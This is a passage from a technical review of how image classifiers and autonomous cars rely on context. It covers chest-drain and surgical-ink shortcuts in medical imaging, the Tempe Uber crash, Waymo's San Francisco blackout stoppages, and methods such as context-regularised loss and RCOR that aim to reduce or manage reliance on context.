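Doctors' actions can also leave cues in an image. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, has air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and a common treatment is a tube that drains the air. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) looked through the errors of a classifier trained on the NIH images and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. A radiologist checked every collapsed lung in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for those without and 0.87 overall. The overall score mostly reflects performance on patients doctors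 had already treated, but missing an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap for a classifier trained on CheXpert, another public collection (0.85 with drains and 0.77 without). In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) used 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. One of their algorithms scored 0.767 on cases with a drain and 0.601 on cases without. This difference can't be explained by doctors inserting drains mostly for large collapses, which are easier to see. Among patients with one collapsed lung, the space between lung and chest wall was wider than 2 cm in 28% of those with a drain and 32% of those without.

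That algorithm did worst at telling collapsed lungs without a tube from uncollapsed lungs with one. It did no better than chance, whatever the size of the collapse. A later version, trained on images with every collapsed lung outlined, scored 0.892 with a tube and 0.831 without, a narrower gap than before. Rueckel and colleagues had also added images from more hospitals, so the outlines may not fully explain the change.

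Chest drains can also mislead an audit about the cause of a performance gap. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a pneumothorax classifier performed significantly differently for men and women, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers tested the classifier on equal proportions of men and women with drains. An auditor who had records of patients' sex but not of their drains could easily have attributed the difference to anatomy.

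Surgical ink caused the opposite error, false alarms. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier approved for use in Europe. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas without markings, then again after drawing on the skin with a violet surgical marker. They also cropped the ink out of the marked photographs.

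| Images | Melanomas detected | False alarms among harmless moles |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| Marked | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

Going by the published percentages, the ink more than tripled the false alarms on the same moles. Winkler and colleagues suggest that melanomas in the training images had ink markings more often than harmless moles did. The cropped images did better than even the unmarked ones, so cropping probably helped in ways besides removing the ink, perhaps by enlarging the mole.

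The small drop in AUC, from 0.969 to 0.922, was a poor indicator of the added false alarms. Ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike, so it changed their ranking much less than it changed the number of moles above the alarm threshold. A clinic that marked every lesion could raise the threshold to compensate, but a clinic that marked only some would need separate thresholds for marked and unmarked lesions, or would have to stop using ink.

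### Newer medical models

Most of these classifiers are several years old and much smaller than current models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general and medical VLMs and found that performance collapsed on particular findings, which the average concealed. To compare demographic groups fairly, the researchers gave each group the same mix of findings and labels. The drain example shows why this is necessary. VLMs therefore still have hidden failures, but a failure on one kind of finding may not come from context, and this comparison doesn't show what happens when a VLM moves to another hospital.

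*From ABCD to AI* reports that apps claimed to detect 95% of melanomas in retrospective trials often struggle to reach 80% when ordinary people use them. The background, camera, light and kinds of lesion photographed all change at home, so the drop can't be attributed to background alone. MC-CXR's matched notes give more direct evidence that context still misleads recent medical models, though its misleading notes are artificial.

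### Moving to another city

The driving equivalent of the test by Zech and colleagues is to train a system in one city and test it in another. Context clearly shifts between Boston and Singapore, the two cities in nuScenes, because traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, which changes where oncoming cars appear. But as in the hospital test, other things change too. The signs, taxis, trucks, plants and light all look different, so lower accuracy in Singapore wouldn't by itself show that a system trained in Boston had relied on the context of its streets.

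Object-only inputs could help separate these causes, as they did for the animals in CounterAnimal. Researchers would also have to compare the result with that of a system trained on the same amount of data from Singapore, because the streets there may simply be harder.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the road was dry and the street lights were on.

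Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that Uber hadn't programmed the car to react to jaywalkers (Smart Cities Dive). This was a mistake about context, but perhaps not a context shift, because the assumption that pedestrians use crosswalks was probably wrong from the start. The nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away, and pedestrians had crossed where Herzberg did before (Streetsblog, 2019). The assumption also seems to have been a design decision, in which case the crash isn't evidence that a network learned a shortcut.

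The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path", according to the NTSB report quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. It switched between labels including "vehicle" and "other", and in the last seconds it identified her as a bicycle. Smart Cities Dive also lists "pedestrian" among the labels, which is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's wording. The newsletter article *Blind Spot* says the system reset its tracking with each new label. The resets may have mattered more than the labels, because her successive positions would have shown something moving towards the car's lane.

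The car also failed to brake hard once a collision was imminent. *Blind Spot* reports that Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, and that the car was still going 40 miles per hour 1.2 seconds before impact. Roughly calculated, a car at that speed covers 21 metres in 1.2 seconds and needs 23 metres to stop if it brakes hard (at 7 m/s²). Full braking at that point could therefore have cut the impact speed to about 10 miles per hour.

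The human backup also failed. The safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device, and less than five months earlier Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan (Fortune, 2019). Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But Uber had made extensive changes, so this claim doesn't show how much difference the assumption about crosswalks made.

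### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power failure put out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Driverless taxis from Waymo stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked intersections. Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025).

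Recognising an unlit signal is partly a matter of appearance, because it looks different from a lit one. The blackout also changed the signal's surroundings. On an ordinary day, a single dark signal is usually caused by a local fault, and the lights at the next corner still work. During the blackout, the next corner was dark too, the streets were congested, and police were directing traffic at some intersections.

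Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops and "successfully traversed more than 7,000" of them on the Saturday of the San Francisco power outage. If so, the cars usually recognised the signals and applied the rule. The figure is Waymo's own count, and without the number of failed crossings it doesn't give a success rate. A photo caption in Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes a car as unable to detect traffic lights, but it's hard to tell from a photograph of a stopped car whether it had failed to recognise a signal or was waiting for permission to go.

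Waymo says the problem arose after recognition. Its cars sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing, and the outage caused so many requests at once that some responses were late. The stopped cars then added to the congestion. Such a system can fail suddenly. For example, if staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally get 2, no car waits long. If an outage raises the number to 15, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes half an hour to answer.

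Autonomous cars generally stop when their systems are uncertain (Fortune, 2025). DriveAnswer would reward a model for declining to answer without enough evidence. A short wait by one car at a broken signal does little harm, but if many cars stop at once, they can block the streets for other traffic, including buses and ambulances. The right decision for the same recognition result can therefore depend on how many other cars are also uncertain.

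Waymo responded by giving its cars more context. According to Smart Cities Dive, a fleet-wide software update supplies them with information about regional power outages. With this information, a car has less need to check whether a dark signal is really out of service. But the cars will need to detect when the information is out of date, because power can return to one block before the next.

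## Trials of training that weakens reliance on context

Researchers have tried to weaken reliance on context during training by changing the images, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) or the weight given to different groups of examples. Most of these methods need labels that ordinary training doesn't, such as an outline of each object or a record of its background. The methods can also lower accuracy on images with the usual context, so a fair trial measures accuracy both on those images and on images where the context is misleading.

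### Adding edited images

The detectors in ContextShift missed far more objects on new backgrounds, so Zlotnikov and colleagues tested whether training on edited pictures would help. They retrained eight versions of YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training photographs plus about 11,000 edited ones, using one kind of edit for each version. Four of the edits rotated, shrank, enlarged or moved the object, and the other four replaced its background with a plain colour, a gradient, noise or a real place. A baseline was trained without edited images. The edits require object outlines, which COCO supplies.

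The table shows AP on 990 original photographs, followed by the share of AP that each version kept under three kinds of edit.

| Edited training images | AP, original | Kept on real places | Kept when rotated | Kept when shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.877 | 34.6% | 59.4% | 81.5% |
| Real places | 0.899 | 38.5% | 63.5% | 84.9% |
| Rotated | 0.899 | 34.8% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| Shrunk | 0.903 | 35.6% | 61.9% | 93.5% |
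| Noise | 0.904 | 35.5% | 62.9% | 82.7% |

Training on rotated objects recovered more than half of the loss from rotation, and training on shrunken ones recovered about two thirds of the loss from shrinking. But training on real places recovered only 6% of the loss from new backgrounds, the edit that tests context most directly.

The paper also reports that training on real places raised the average share of AP kept on the other four edits by 11.3 points. But the baseline average in that comparison includes a fifth edit, the background change, on which every version did badly. On the same four edits, the baseline kept 87.2% of its AP and the retrained model kept 87.9%, a gain of 0.7 points.

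All eight versions beat the baseline on original photographs, which suggests the edits did no harm there. However, AP and the number of misses per image add up to exactly 1 for every version, so they may be the same measurement in two forms. The retrained models also produced 22% to 36% more detections, and the published results for original photographs don't show how many of these were false. Each version had a single training run, and there was no control model trained on 11,000 extra unedited images.

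### Penalising evidence outside the object

In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) changed the loss instead of the images. For each training image, their method needs a mask that separates the object from its context. An automatic segmentation model can produce the masks, and the classifier doesn't need them after training.

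The method starts with an attribution map, which shows how much each part of the image contributes to a class's score. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 ends with a coarse grid, usually 7 by 7 cells, with a list of features in each cell. The final layer computes a class's score as a weighted sum of these features across all the cells, so one can calculate how much each cell contributes.

A map for one class can still mislead, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If a cell adds 5 to every class's score, it looks important but has no effect on the answer. Setpal and Liu therefore subtract one class's map from another's. Let $c^k_{ij}$ be what cell $(i,j)$ contributes to the true class minus what it contributes to class $k$. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is then

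$$\log \sum_k \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{\text{all cells}} c^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

This loss falls whenever a cell favours the true class, wherever the cell is. Context-regularised cross-entropy changes the sign and takes the absolute value outside the object:

$$\log \sum_k \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{\text{object}} c^k_{ij} + \sum_{\text{context}} \bigl|c^k_{ij}\bigr|\Bigr)$$

Suppose a training picture shows a waterbird on a lake, and the only other class is "landbird". The cells on the bird add a total of 2 to the score for "waterbird" relative to "landbird", and those on the lake add 3. Ordinary cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-5})$, about 0.007, which leaves almost nothing to improve. The new loss is $\log(1+e^{-2+3})$, about 1.31, but it would fall to $\log(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.13, if the lake contributed nothing. Training with the new loss therefore pushes the lake's contribution towards zero, even though the lake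 is evidence for the correct class.

### Results on four datasets

Setpal and Liu used Waterbirds-100, a version of the pasted-bird test Waterbirds in which every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. Because the background predicts the label perfectly in training, ordinary training doesn't push a model to use the bird rather than the background. The test set also includes birds on the opposite background.

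Spawrious has AI-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of setting. In one version, the training pictures pair each breed with one setting, and in another they pair groups of breeds with groups of settings. Both versions come in three levels of difficulty, and the test pictures show breeds in settings where they never appeared during training.

The other two datasets use photographs. ImageNet-BG replaces the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures. Hard ImageNet has 15 ImageNet classes with strong context, such as baseball players and snorkels, and tests whether a model still gives the right label when the object is hidden. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-50. The Spawrious row is for the hardest level of the version with groups of breeds.

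| Test | Ordinary training | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-100, usual background | 98.7% | 94.4% |
| Waterbirds-100, opposite background | 41.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet, original background | 82.9% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet-BG, new background | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| Spawrious, new combinations | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| Hard ImageNet, object visible | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| Hard ImageNet, object behind a grey box | 79.4% | 45.8% |

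(Lower is better in the last row, where guessing would give about 7%. The results for Spawrious don't include a test with the usual settings.)

The new loss raises average accuracy only if context misleads often enough. On Waterbirds-100, it lowers accuracy by 4.3 points on usual backgrounds and raises it by 31.6 on opposite ones, so the average improves once about 12% of the birds are on the opposite background. On ImageNet, it lowers accuracy by 1.1 points on pictures with unchanged backgrounds and raises it by 0.9 on those with changed ones, so more than half of the pictures would need a changed background before the average improved.

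On Hard ImageNet, the new model is worse at guessing the label from context, but its accuracy when the object is visible is also 4.4 points lower. The test has no pictures with misleading context, so it shows the drawback of relying less on context but not the benefit. Objects fill only 14% of these pictures on average, which Setpal and Liu suggest makes the drop in accuracy larger.

On Waterbirds-100, the share of the evidence from context cells fell from 46% to 13%. The loss directly reduces something close to this share, so the accuracy figures are better evidence that the method works. By the last layer, each cell also contains information from much of the image, not just the pixels beneath it, so the background can still affect the answer through the cells on the bird. This may partly explain why accuracy still drops by 21 points on opposite backgrounds.

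Setpal and Liu say that rough masks are good enough. They tested this by shifting, rotating and resizing the masks until they overlapped the originals by only about 50%. On Waterbirds-100, accuracy on opposite backgrounds barely changed, at 72.6%. But accuracy fell to 82.2% on Spawrious and 74.9% on ImageNet-BG, almost the same as with ordinary training, so rough masks removed most of the gain on both.

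The new loss had the highest accuracy under context shift of all the methods in the main comparison. On Waterbirds-100, though, it beat the next best method, Causal Feature Alignment, by only 0.6 points, and its results varied by several points between runs. Setpal and Liu also left the penalty strength of three rival methods at its default, even though they say such settings need careful tuning. Their method has no such setting, but it doesn't extend naturally to vision transformers.

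Setpal and Liu also tried adding a second copy of each training image, with the object pasted onto a background from another class. On Waterbirds-100, this worked much better than the new loss alone, reaching 90.6% accuracy on opposite backgrounds and 96.0% on usual ones. But it lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 43.0% on the hardest Spawrious test, and from 74.8% to 72.8% on ImageNet-BG. They explain that pasting helps on Waterbirds because its test images are made the same way. That could account for the lack of gains on the other two datasets, but not for the 38.5-point drop on Spawrious.

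### Matching features across backgrounds

Pasting an object onto several backgrounds also makes it possible to train a model to represent the object in the same way on all of them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Beyond Contrast*, did this with open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a phrase describes instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. (They are a different group from the one behind ORIC.)

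The researchers had ChatGPT write descriptions of seasons, skies and landscapes, and an image generator turned these into about 145,000 backgrounds. They then used a segmentation model to cut objects out of training photographs and pasted them onto the new backgrounds. The model used the photographs' labelled boxes as a guide, so the method doesn't need hand-drawn outlines.

The model summarises each picture as a list of numbers, $f$. Let $m$ be the average of these lists for the same kind of object on different backgrounds. The added loss is

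$$-\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(f,m))}{\sum_{f'} \exp(\text{sim}(f,f'))}$$

where "sim" is cosine similarity and the sum covers the pictures in the batch. The loss is small when pictures of the same kind of object have similar features and pictures of other kinds don't.

To test robustness, the researchers took the 10,578 images of D³, a test with detailed object descriptions, and added three copies of each with new backgrounds. The table gives AP out of 100 for two detectors.

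| Detector | Original images | Test with new backgrounds | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP-T | 19.1 | 16.8 | 12% |
| GLIP-T with consistency training | 30.0 | 29.6 | 1% |
| FIBER-B | 22.7 | 20.1 | 11% |
| FIBER-B with consistency training | 37.6 | 33.1 | 12% |

Consistency training made the AP of both detectors much higher, but it made only GLIP-T less sensitive to the background. When the background changed, FIBER-B lost about the same share of its AP as before training, which was a larger drop in points. A quarter of the images in the altered test are unchanged originals, so the drop on the altered images alone is probably larger. The test backgrounds are new, but they come from the same process as the training backgrounds, which should favour the trained models.

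Training on the generated images without the added loss raised AP on the original D³ images to 23.2 for GLIP-T and 29.1 for FIBER-B, so the loss accounts for more than half of the total gain. The researchers didn't test these versions on new backgrounds or train a version on the same photographs with their original backgrounds, so it's unclear how much the varied backgrounds helped. Tuning may also have inflated the gains, because the paper compares settings of the added loss by their scores on D³ and the other main test. FIBER-B's AP on D³ ranged from 31.5 to 37.6 across these settings.

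The quality of the cut-outs mattered a lot. When the researchers pasted whole boxes, including the old background inside them, FIBER-B scored 20.9, which was lower than before the extra training.

### Giving more weight to rare combinations

An older approach leaves the images unchanged and groups them by label and context. With two kinds of bird and two backgrounds, there are four groups. The figures below are invented.

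| Group | Test images | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 450 | 98% |
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 96% |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 60% |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 40% |

Average accuracy is 92.3%, because the first two groups make up most of the test. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, here 40%. Researchers report it because good results on common combinations can keep the average high even when a model fails on rare ones.

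Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains for this measure by giving the worst group more weight. It requires a context label for every training image. It also requires examples of each combination of object and context, so it can't help with Waterbirds-100, where two of the four groups have no training images. In Madras and Zemel's tests, it helped much less on unedited photographs than on images with pasted birds.

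Last-layer retraining needs fewer labels. The designer trains a network as usual, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This can work only if the network still represents the object well and the last layer gives context too much weight.

### Medical classifiers and chest drains

In medical images, a mask can mark the abnormality. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) examined whether models rely less on spurious features when the training labels also include the abnormality's location. These labels are expensive because someone with medical training has to mark each image.

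Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, instead use a label for whether each X-ray shows a chest drain. In their training set, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of other patients. If half of all patients have a collapsed lung, the chance of having one is 75% for patients with a drain and 25% for those without. Ordinary training builds these two prior probabilities into the model's scores.

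Their remedy adjusts the scores as if collapsed lungs were equally common in both groups. In the example, this means dividing the odds by three for patients with a drain and multiplying them by three for the others. A score of 60% becomes 33% with a drain and 82% without one. In practice, they fit the adjustment separately for each group on validation images. The network stays the same, but a person or a program has to check every new X-ray for a drain.

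A standard network was tested on two sets of X-rays. In the first, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. In the second, every patient had a drain except those with a collapsed lung.

| Scores | AUC, usual pairing | AUC, reversed pairing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low if either of them is low. Last-layer retraining scored 0.56 on this measure. An AUC of 0.23 is well below chance, so the original model usually ranked a healthy lung with a drain above a collapsed lung without one. The adjusted scores did much better, which shows that the network had learned something about lungs as well as drains.

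These figures are uncertain because the test had only 100 images, about 25 of each combination. By a rough calculation, an AUC of 0.73 has a margin of error of about 0.14. The drain labels came from another classifier, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 images, although Kina and Petersen kept only the X-rays with its most confident predictions.

They also designed a training loss that penalises differences in average score between patients with and without drains who have the same diagnosis. It did better than the other training methods they tried, but for the standard network, adjusting the scores afterwards worked even better. On a second collection of X-rays, the adjustment also beat the method by Saab and colleagues.

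### Useful surroundings and treatment marks

One objection to all these methods is that they discard useful information. Parmar and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, found evidence for this in medical images. Methods that made models rely only on the abnormality did no better than ordinary training, because some of the surrounding area also helps with diagnosis. Wider masks that included all the relevant regions significantly improved results on images from other sources, but the methods still needed more training data to beat ordinary training.

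But some cues are worth discarding even where they predict the label almost perfectly. At every hospital, a chest drain is a sign that a doctor has already found and treated a collapsed lung. Much of the fall in AUC on the usual pairing, from 0.995 to 0.73, came from the model losing its ability to recognise patients who had already been diagnosed. A hospital's metal marker is also worth discarding, because it carries no information about the lungs, however well it predicts pneumonia in one collection.

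A mask doesn't separate these two kinds of cue. It can exclude healthy tissue that a radiologist would use for comparison and include a drain that lies inside the collapsed area. Drain labels let training reduce reliance on the drain without discarding the rest of the chest, but someone has to suspect the drain first. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an attempt to remove that requirement, in which an AI agent looks for features that seem spurious and uses them to label the images. The agent needs enough medical knowledge to tell a sign of treatment from a sign of disease.

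## Trials of methods that decide when to use context

Training a model to rely less on context affects how it handles every image, including those where context would help. Other methods keep the context and decide when to use it. Stable Feature Boosting and covariate selection decide once for a whole batch of data from a new environment. Most of the methods below decide for a single picture or traffic scene, so they could help a radiologist who has only one X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital.

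### How RCOR chooses between a crop and the whole picture

Janouskova and colleagues propose RCOR (Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition), a method that classifies an object with and without its surroundings and keeps one of the two answers. It works with existing classifiers, although further training on cropped images can help.

1. A detector called OWLv2 draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, without naming it, and gives each box an objectness score $w$. RCOR keeps the box with the highest score and any others above 0.2.
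2. A classifier labels each crop and the whole picture, with a confidence $p$ for each answer.
3. RCOR selects the crop with the largest $w \times p$. The objectness score counts against crops that show only part of an object, which a classifier may still label confidently.
4. RCOR gives the selected crop's label if $w \times p$ for that crop exceeds $w_1 \times p_{\text{whole}}$, where $w_1$ is the highest objectness score of any box. Otherwise it gives the whole picture's label.

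Take an invented photograph of a cheetah on snow, next to a signpost.

| Input | Label | Objectness | Confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop of the signpost | street sign | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Crop of the cheetah | cheetah | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.405 |
| Whole picture | snow leopard | 0.50 (the highest of any box) | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The cheetah crop scores higher than the signpost crop and then higher than the whole picture, so RCOR outputs "cheetah". If the classifier had assigned "snow leopard" a probability of 95%, the last product would have been 0.475 and RCOR would have output the wrong answer.

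When the selected crop is also the most prominent object, $w$ is the same on both sides, so the rule picks the more confident answer. Otherwise the crop needs extra confidence to be chosen. Here it needs more than 0.35/0.45, or about 78%, against the whole picture's 70%.

The rule does not check whether the object and background usually appear together. When they suggest different answers, it works only if the correct answer has the higher confidence.

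### Accuracy with informative and misleading backgrounds

The table shows SigLIP2's accuracy. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that its makers selected because classifiers got them wrong.

| Test | Whole picture | Object only | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.12% | 77.15% | 82.41% |
| CounterAnimal, common backgrounds | 91.95% | 90.96% | 92.58% |
| CounterAnimal, rare backgrounds | 82.42% | 83.02% | 84.31% |
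| ImageNet-A | 60.93% | 64.63% | 65.87% |
| Hard ImageNet | 74.40% | 57.33% | 73.07% |

On ImageNet, cropping lowers SigLIP2's accuracy by five points, and RCOR recovers the loss. On CounterAnimal's rare backgrounds, RCOR does better than using the crop or the whole picture alone. Its accuracy is still 8.3 points lower on rare backgrounds than on common ones, compared with a gap of 9.5 points for whole pictures.

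On Hard ImageNet, RCOR is slightly less accurate than classifying the whole picture. If the test uses ImageNet's 50 validation pictures for each of its 15 classes, as the percentages suggest, RCOR gets 10 fewer of the 750 pictures right. Janouskova and colleagues attribute this to the detector boxing the wrong thing. They checked this with ConvNeXt by giving the detector the true label. RCOR then beat whole-picture classification by 0.8 points, or by 4.1 after further training on crops.

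But better boxes also lowered ConvNeXt's object-only accuracy from 76.4% to 66.3% when it had no such training. The original boxes may have included some useful surroundings, so part of the loss from cropping may come from missing context rather than missed objects.

Stronger classifiers may gain less from RCOR. EVA-02, a large supervised model, had an accuracy of 90.05% on whole ImageNet pictures and 89.29% with RCOR. On CounterAnimal's rare backgrounds, RCOR raised EVA-02's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

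### Fungi in their habitat and dogs out of place

Many fungi grow only in certain places, so their surroundings help to identify them. On FungiTastic, a collection of fungus photographs, ConvNeXt's accuracy, averaged over species, was 47.57% on whole pictures, 44.96% on crops and 48.17% with RCOR. Cropping lowered the accuracy of BioCLIP, a VLM for biology, by 4.9 points according to the results table (6.8 according to the text). Missing habitat may explain these losses, but the detector also located fungi less reliably, and a crop can cut out neighbouring specimens of the same species.

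Janouskova and colleagues, rather than RCOR itself, determined that context is useful here. After a check on validation images, they changed the rule for fungi to give the whole picture a weight of 1 in place of $w_1$. In the cheetah example, this change would raise the whole picture's product from 0.35 to 0.70, and the prediction would be "snow leopard".

They also tried using written records instead of the visible surroundings. They computed a prior from how often each species occurs in each habitat and used it to reweight the classifier's answers. This raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3% on whole pictures and from 44.0% to 48.2% on crops. Records of the month or of what the fungus was growing on added a little under two points.

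In theory, such a prior suits crops better, because a whole picture already shows the habitat and using the record as well would count it twice. Habitat records did help slightly more on crops than on whole pictures, but records of what the fungus grew on helped slightly less. Even without the records, crops did no worse than whole pictures in this experiment, which used a larger ConvNeXt, so it isn't clear how much cropping hurts recognition of fungi.

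Context misleads on Spawrious, where generated dogs appear against different backgrounds in training and testing. ConvNeXt's accuracy was 37.91% on whole pictures, 94.31% on crops and 82.95% with RCOR. The background predicted the breed so well in training that the network could assign high confidence to a breed from the background alone. If it gives the wrong breed 98% confidence on the whole picture and the right breed 93% on the crop, and the dog is the only object, RCOR picks the wrong breed. RCOR's accuracy was 11 percentage points lower than that of crops alone, so it must have chosen a wrong whole-picture answer over a correct crop answer on at least 11% of the test pictures.

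SigLIP2, which was not trained on these dogs, got 95.33% on whole pictures and 96.46% on crops. The danger is therefore greatest for a classifier trained on data with the misleading correlation, and ordinary validation wouldn't reveal it. Janouskova and colleagues found that ConvNeXt's test accuracy varied a lot between saved versions of the network, while validation accuracy was too close to perfect to help choose among them.

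### Gains from a second look

Classifying a picture twice can raise accuracy even when context plays no part. If the two attempts make different mistakes, picking the more confident answer will often correct an error. This is called ensembling, and Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that it explains part of RCOR's gain. On Stanford Dogs, where they say the background plays no obvious role, cropping lowered SigLIP2's accuracy by 0.5 points but RCOR raised it by 0.8.

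Cropping also enlarges the object. The results for ConvNeXt include a central crop, which cuts off the edges of the picture without first locating an object.

| Test | Whole picture | Central crop | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.35% | 82.89% | 83.38% |
| CounterAnimal, rare backgrounds | 71.62% | 76.68% | 77.69% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.36% | 13.77% | 25.64% |

On CounterAnimal's rare backgrounds, the central crop accounts for 5.1 of the 6.1 points that RCOR gains. Such classifiers are normally tested on a central crop, so RCOR improves on standard practice there by about one point. Finding the object matters much more on ImageNet-A. Researchers could separate the effect of context from that of ensembling by applying RCOR's rule to randomly placed crops of the same number and sizes.

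Choosing by confidence can work even when the confidence is inaccurate. If a classifier is equally overconfident about the crop and the whole picture, the right answer can still rank higher. The method fails when misleading context raises confidence in the whole picture, as it did on Spawrious. In Mammen and colleagues' driving tests, glare lowered one model's accuracy, apparently without lowering its confidence, which is another reason for caution.

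Janouskova and colleagues also tried training a layer to combine the two answers. The layer could help when the test data resembled the training data, but the benefit didn't carry over reliably to other datasets. Anyone deploying RCOR would therefore want some labelled pictures with misleading context from the new setting, to check which answer determines the final prediction.

### Predicting which features matter

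RCOR chooses between two answers after it has both, whereas *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) proposed choosing which features to use before making a prediction. In the paper's example, a car in the next lane slows down. At a crosswalk, its driver may have seen a pedestrian whom the car blocks from view, so stopping is wise. Elsewhere, the driver may just be turning left, and braking for no reason could cause a rear-end collision. A model that always ignored the next lane, or always copied it, would get one of these cases wrong.

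In this method, people first mark which features matter in a small share of the training examples. One model learns from these marks to predict which features matter in other examples. A second model learns the actual task from examples in which noise or zeros replace the irrelevant features. At deployment, the first model selects the relevant features and the second uses them to give the answer.

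Ghosal and colleagues argue that a single network has trouble learning to identify the kind of situation it is in while also learning which cues to use there. It can identify the situation only by which cues work, but it must identify the situation before it can learn to use those cues.

The method was tested on a version of Waterbirds in which 5% of the birds are blurred and cropped, so that the background is the better clue in those pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 67% with ordinary training, 60% with group DRO and 72.8% with the new method. A version given the information on which birds were blurred, instead of predicting it, reached 73%.

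The annotations covered 10% of the training pictures, and fewer might have been enough. The first model identified blurred birds with 95.3% accuracy after training on 1% of the pictures, compared with 99.9% after 10%. But the method also used an outline of each bird, even in the test pictures, to select which pixels to replace, so the 10% figure understates the amount of annotation required.

The worst-group figure also leaves out blurred birds on the opposite background, because Ghosal and colleagues consider them impossible to identify. A model that decides to trust the background gets these pictures wrong.

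For driving, the researchers used Waymo recordings in which people had marked the road users that matter to the car's path. The first model agreed with people 84.9% of the time when trained on 20% of the marked scenes, and 83% when trained on 5%. In scenes with every irrelevant road user deleted, the second model predicted the car's path with an average error of 0.774, compared with 0.817 for ordinary training. This shows that the model depended less on irrelevant traffic, but not that it made better use of a relevant car, such as the one braking at the crosswalk.

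### Adding and subtracting context inside a network

Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Context is All You Need*, leave the picture alone and change the network's internal features. Their method, CONTXT, starts by averaging the features of several pictures from one setting, such as farms. The result is a context vector $c$. If $h$ is the list of features for a new picture, the method replaces it with

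$$h' = h + \alpha\,(c - h)$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the picture towards the farm and a negative one moves it away. To deal with an unfamiliar setting, the method adds the training context with strength $\alpha$ and subtracts the new context with strength $\beta$:

$$h' = (1 - \alpha + \beta)\,h + \alpha\,c_{\text{train}} - \beta\,c_{\text{new}}$$

The rearranged formula, which isn't in the paper, suggests why the two operations work better together. With $\beta = 0$, the picture's own features fade as $\alpha$ rises, until only the average farm is left at $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha = \beta$, the features keep their full weight and the picture shifts by the difference between the two settings.

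Delanois and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cow on a beach, which a standard classifier labelled "French bulldog". Adding the farm vector changed the answer to "ox", but only over a narrow range of strengths. When the farm vector was too strong, the classifier answered "barn". Also subtracting the beach vector widened the range that gave "ox". When they added a city vector instead of the farm vector, the classifier never gave the correct answer, whether or not they subtracted the beach vector. The example uses a single photograph, and each vector was made from six to eight web images, so it doesn't show how often a wrong vector makes the classifier's answers worse, or by how much.

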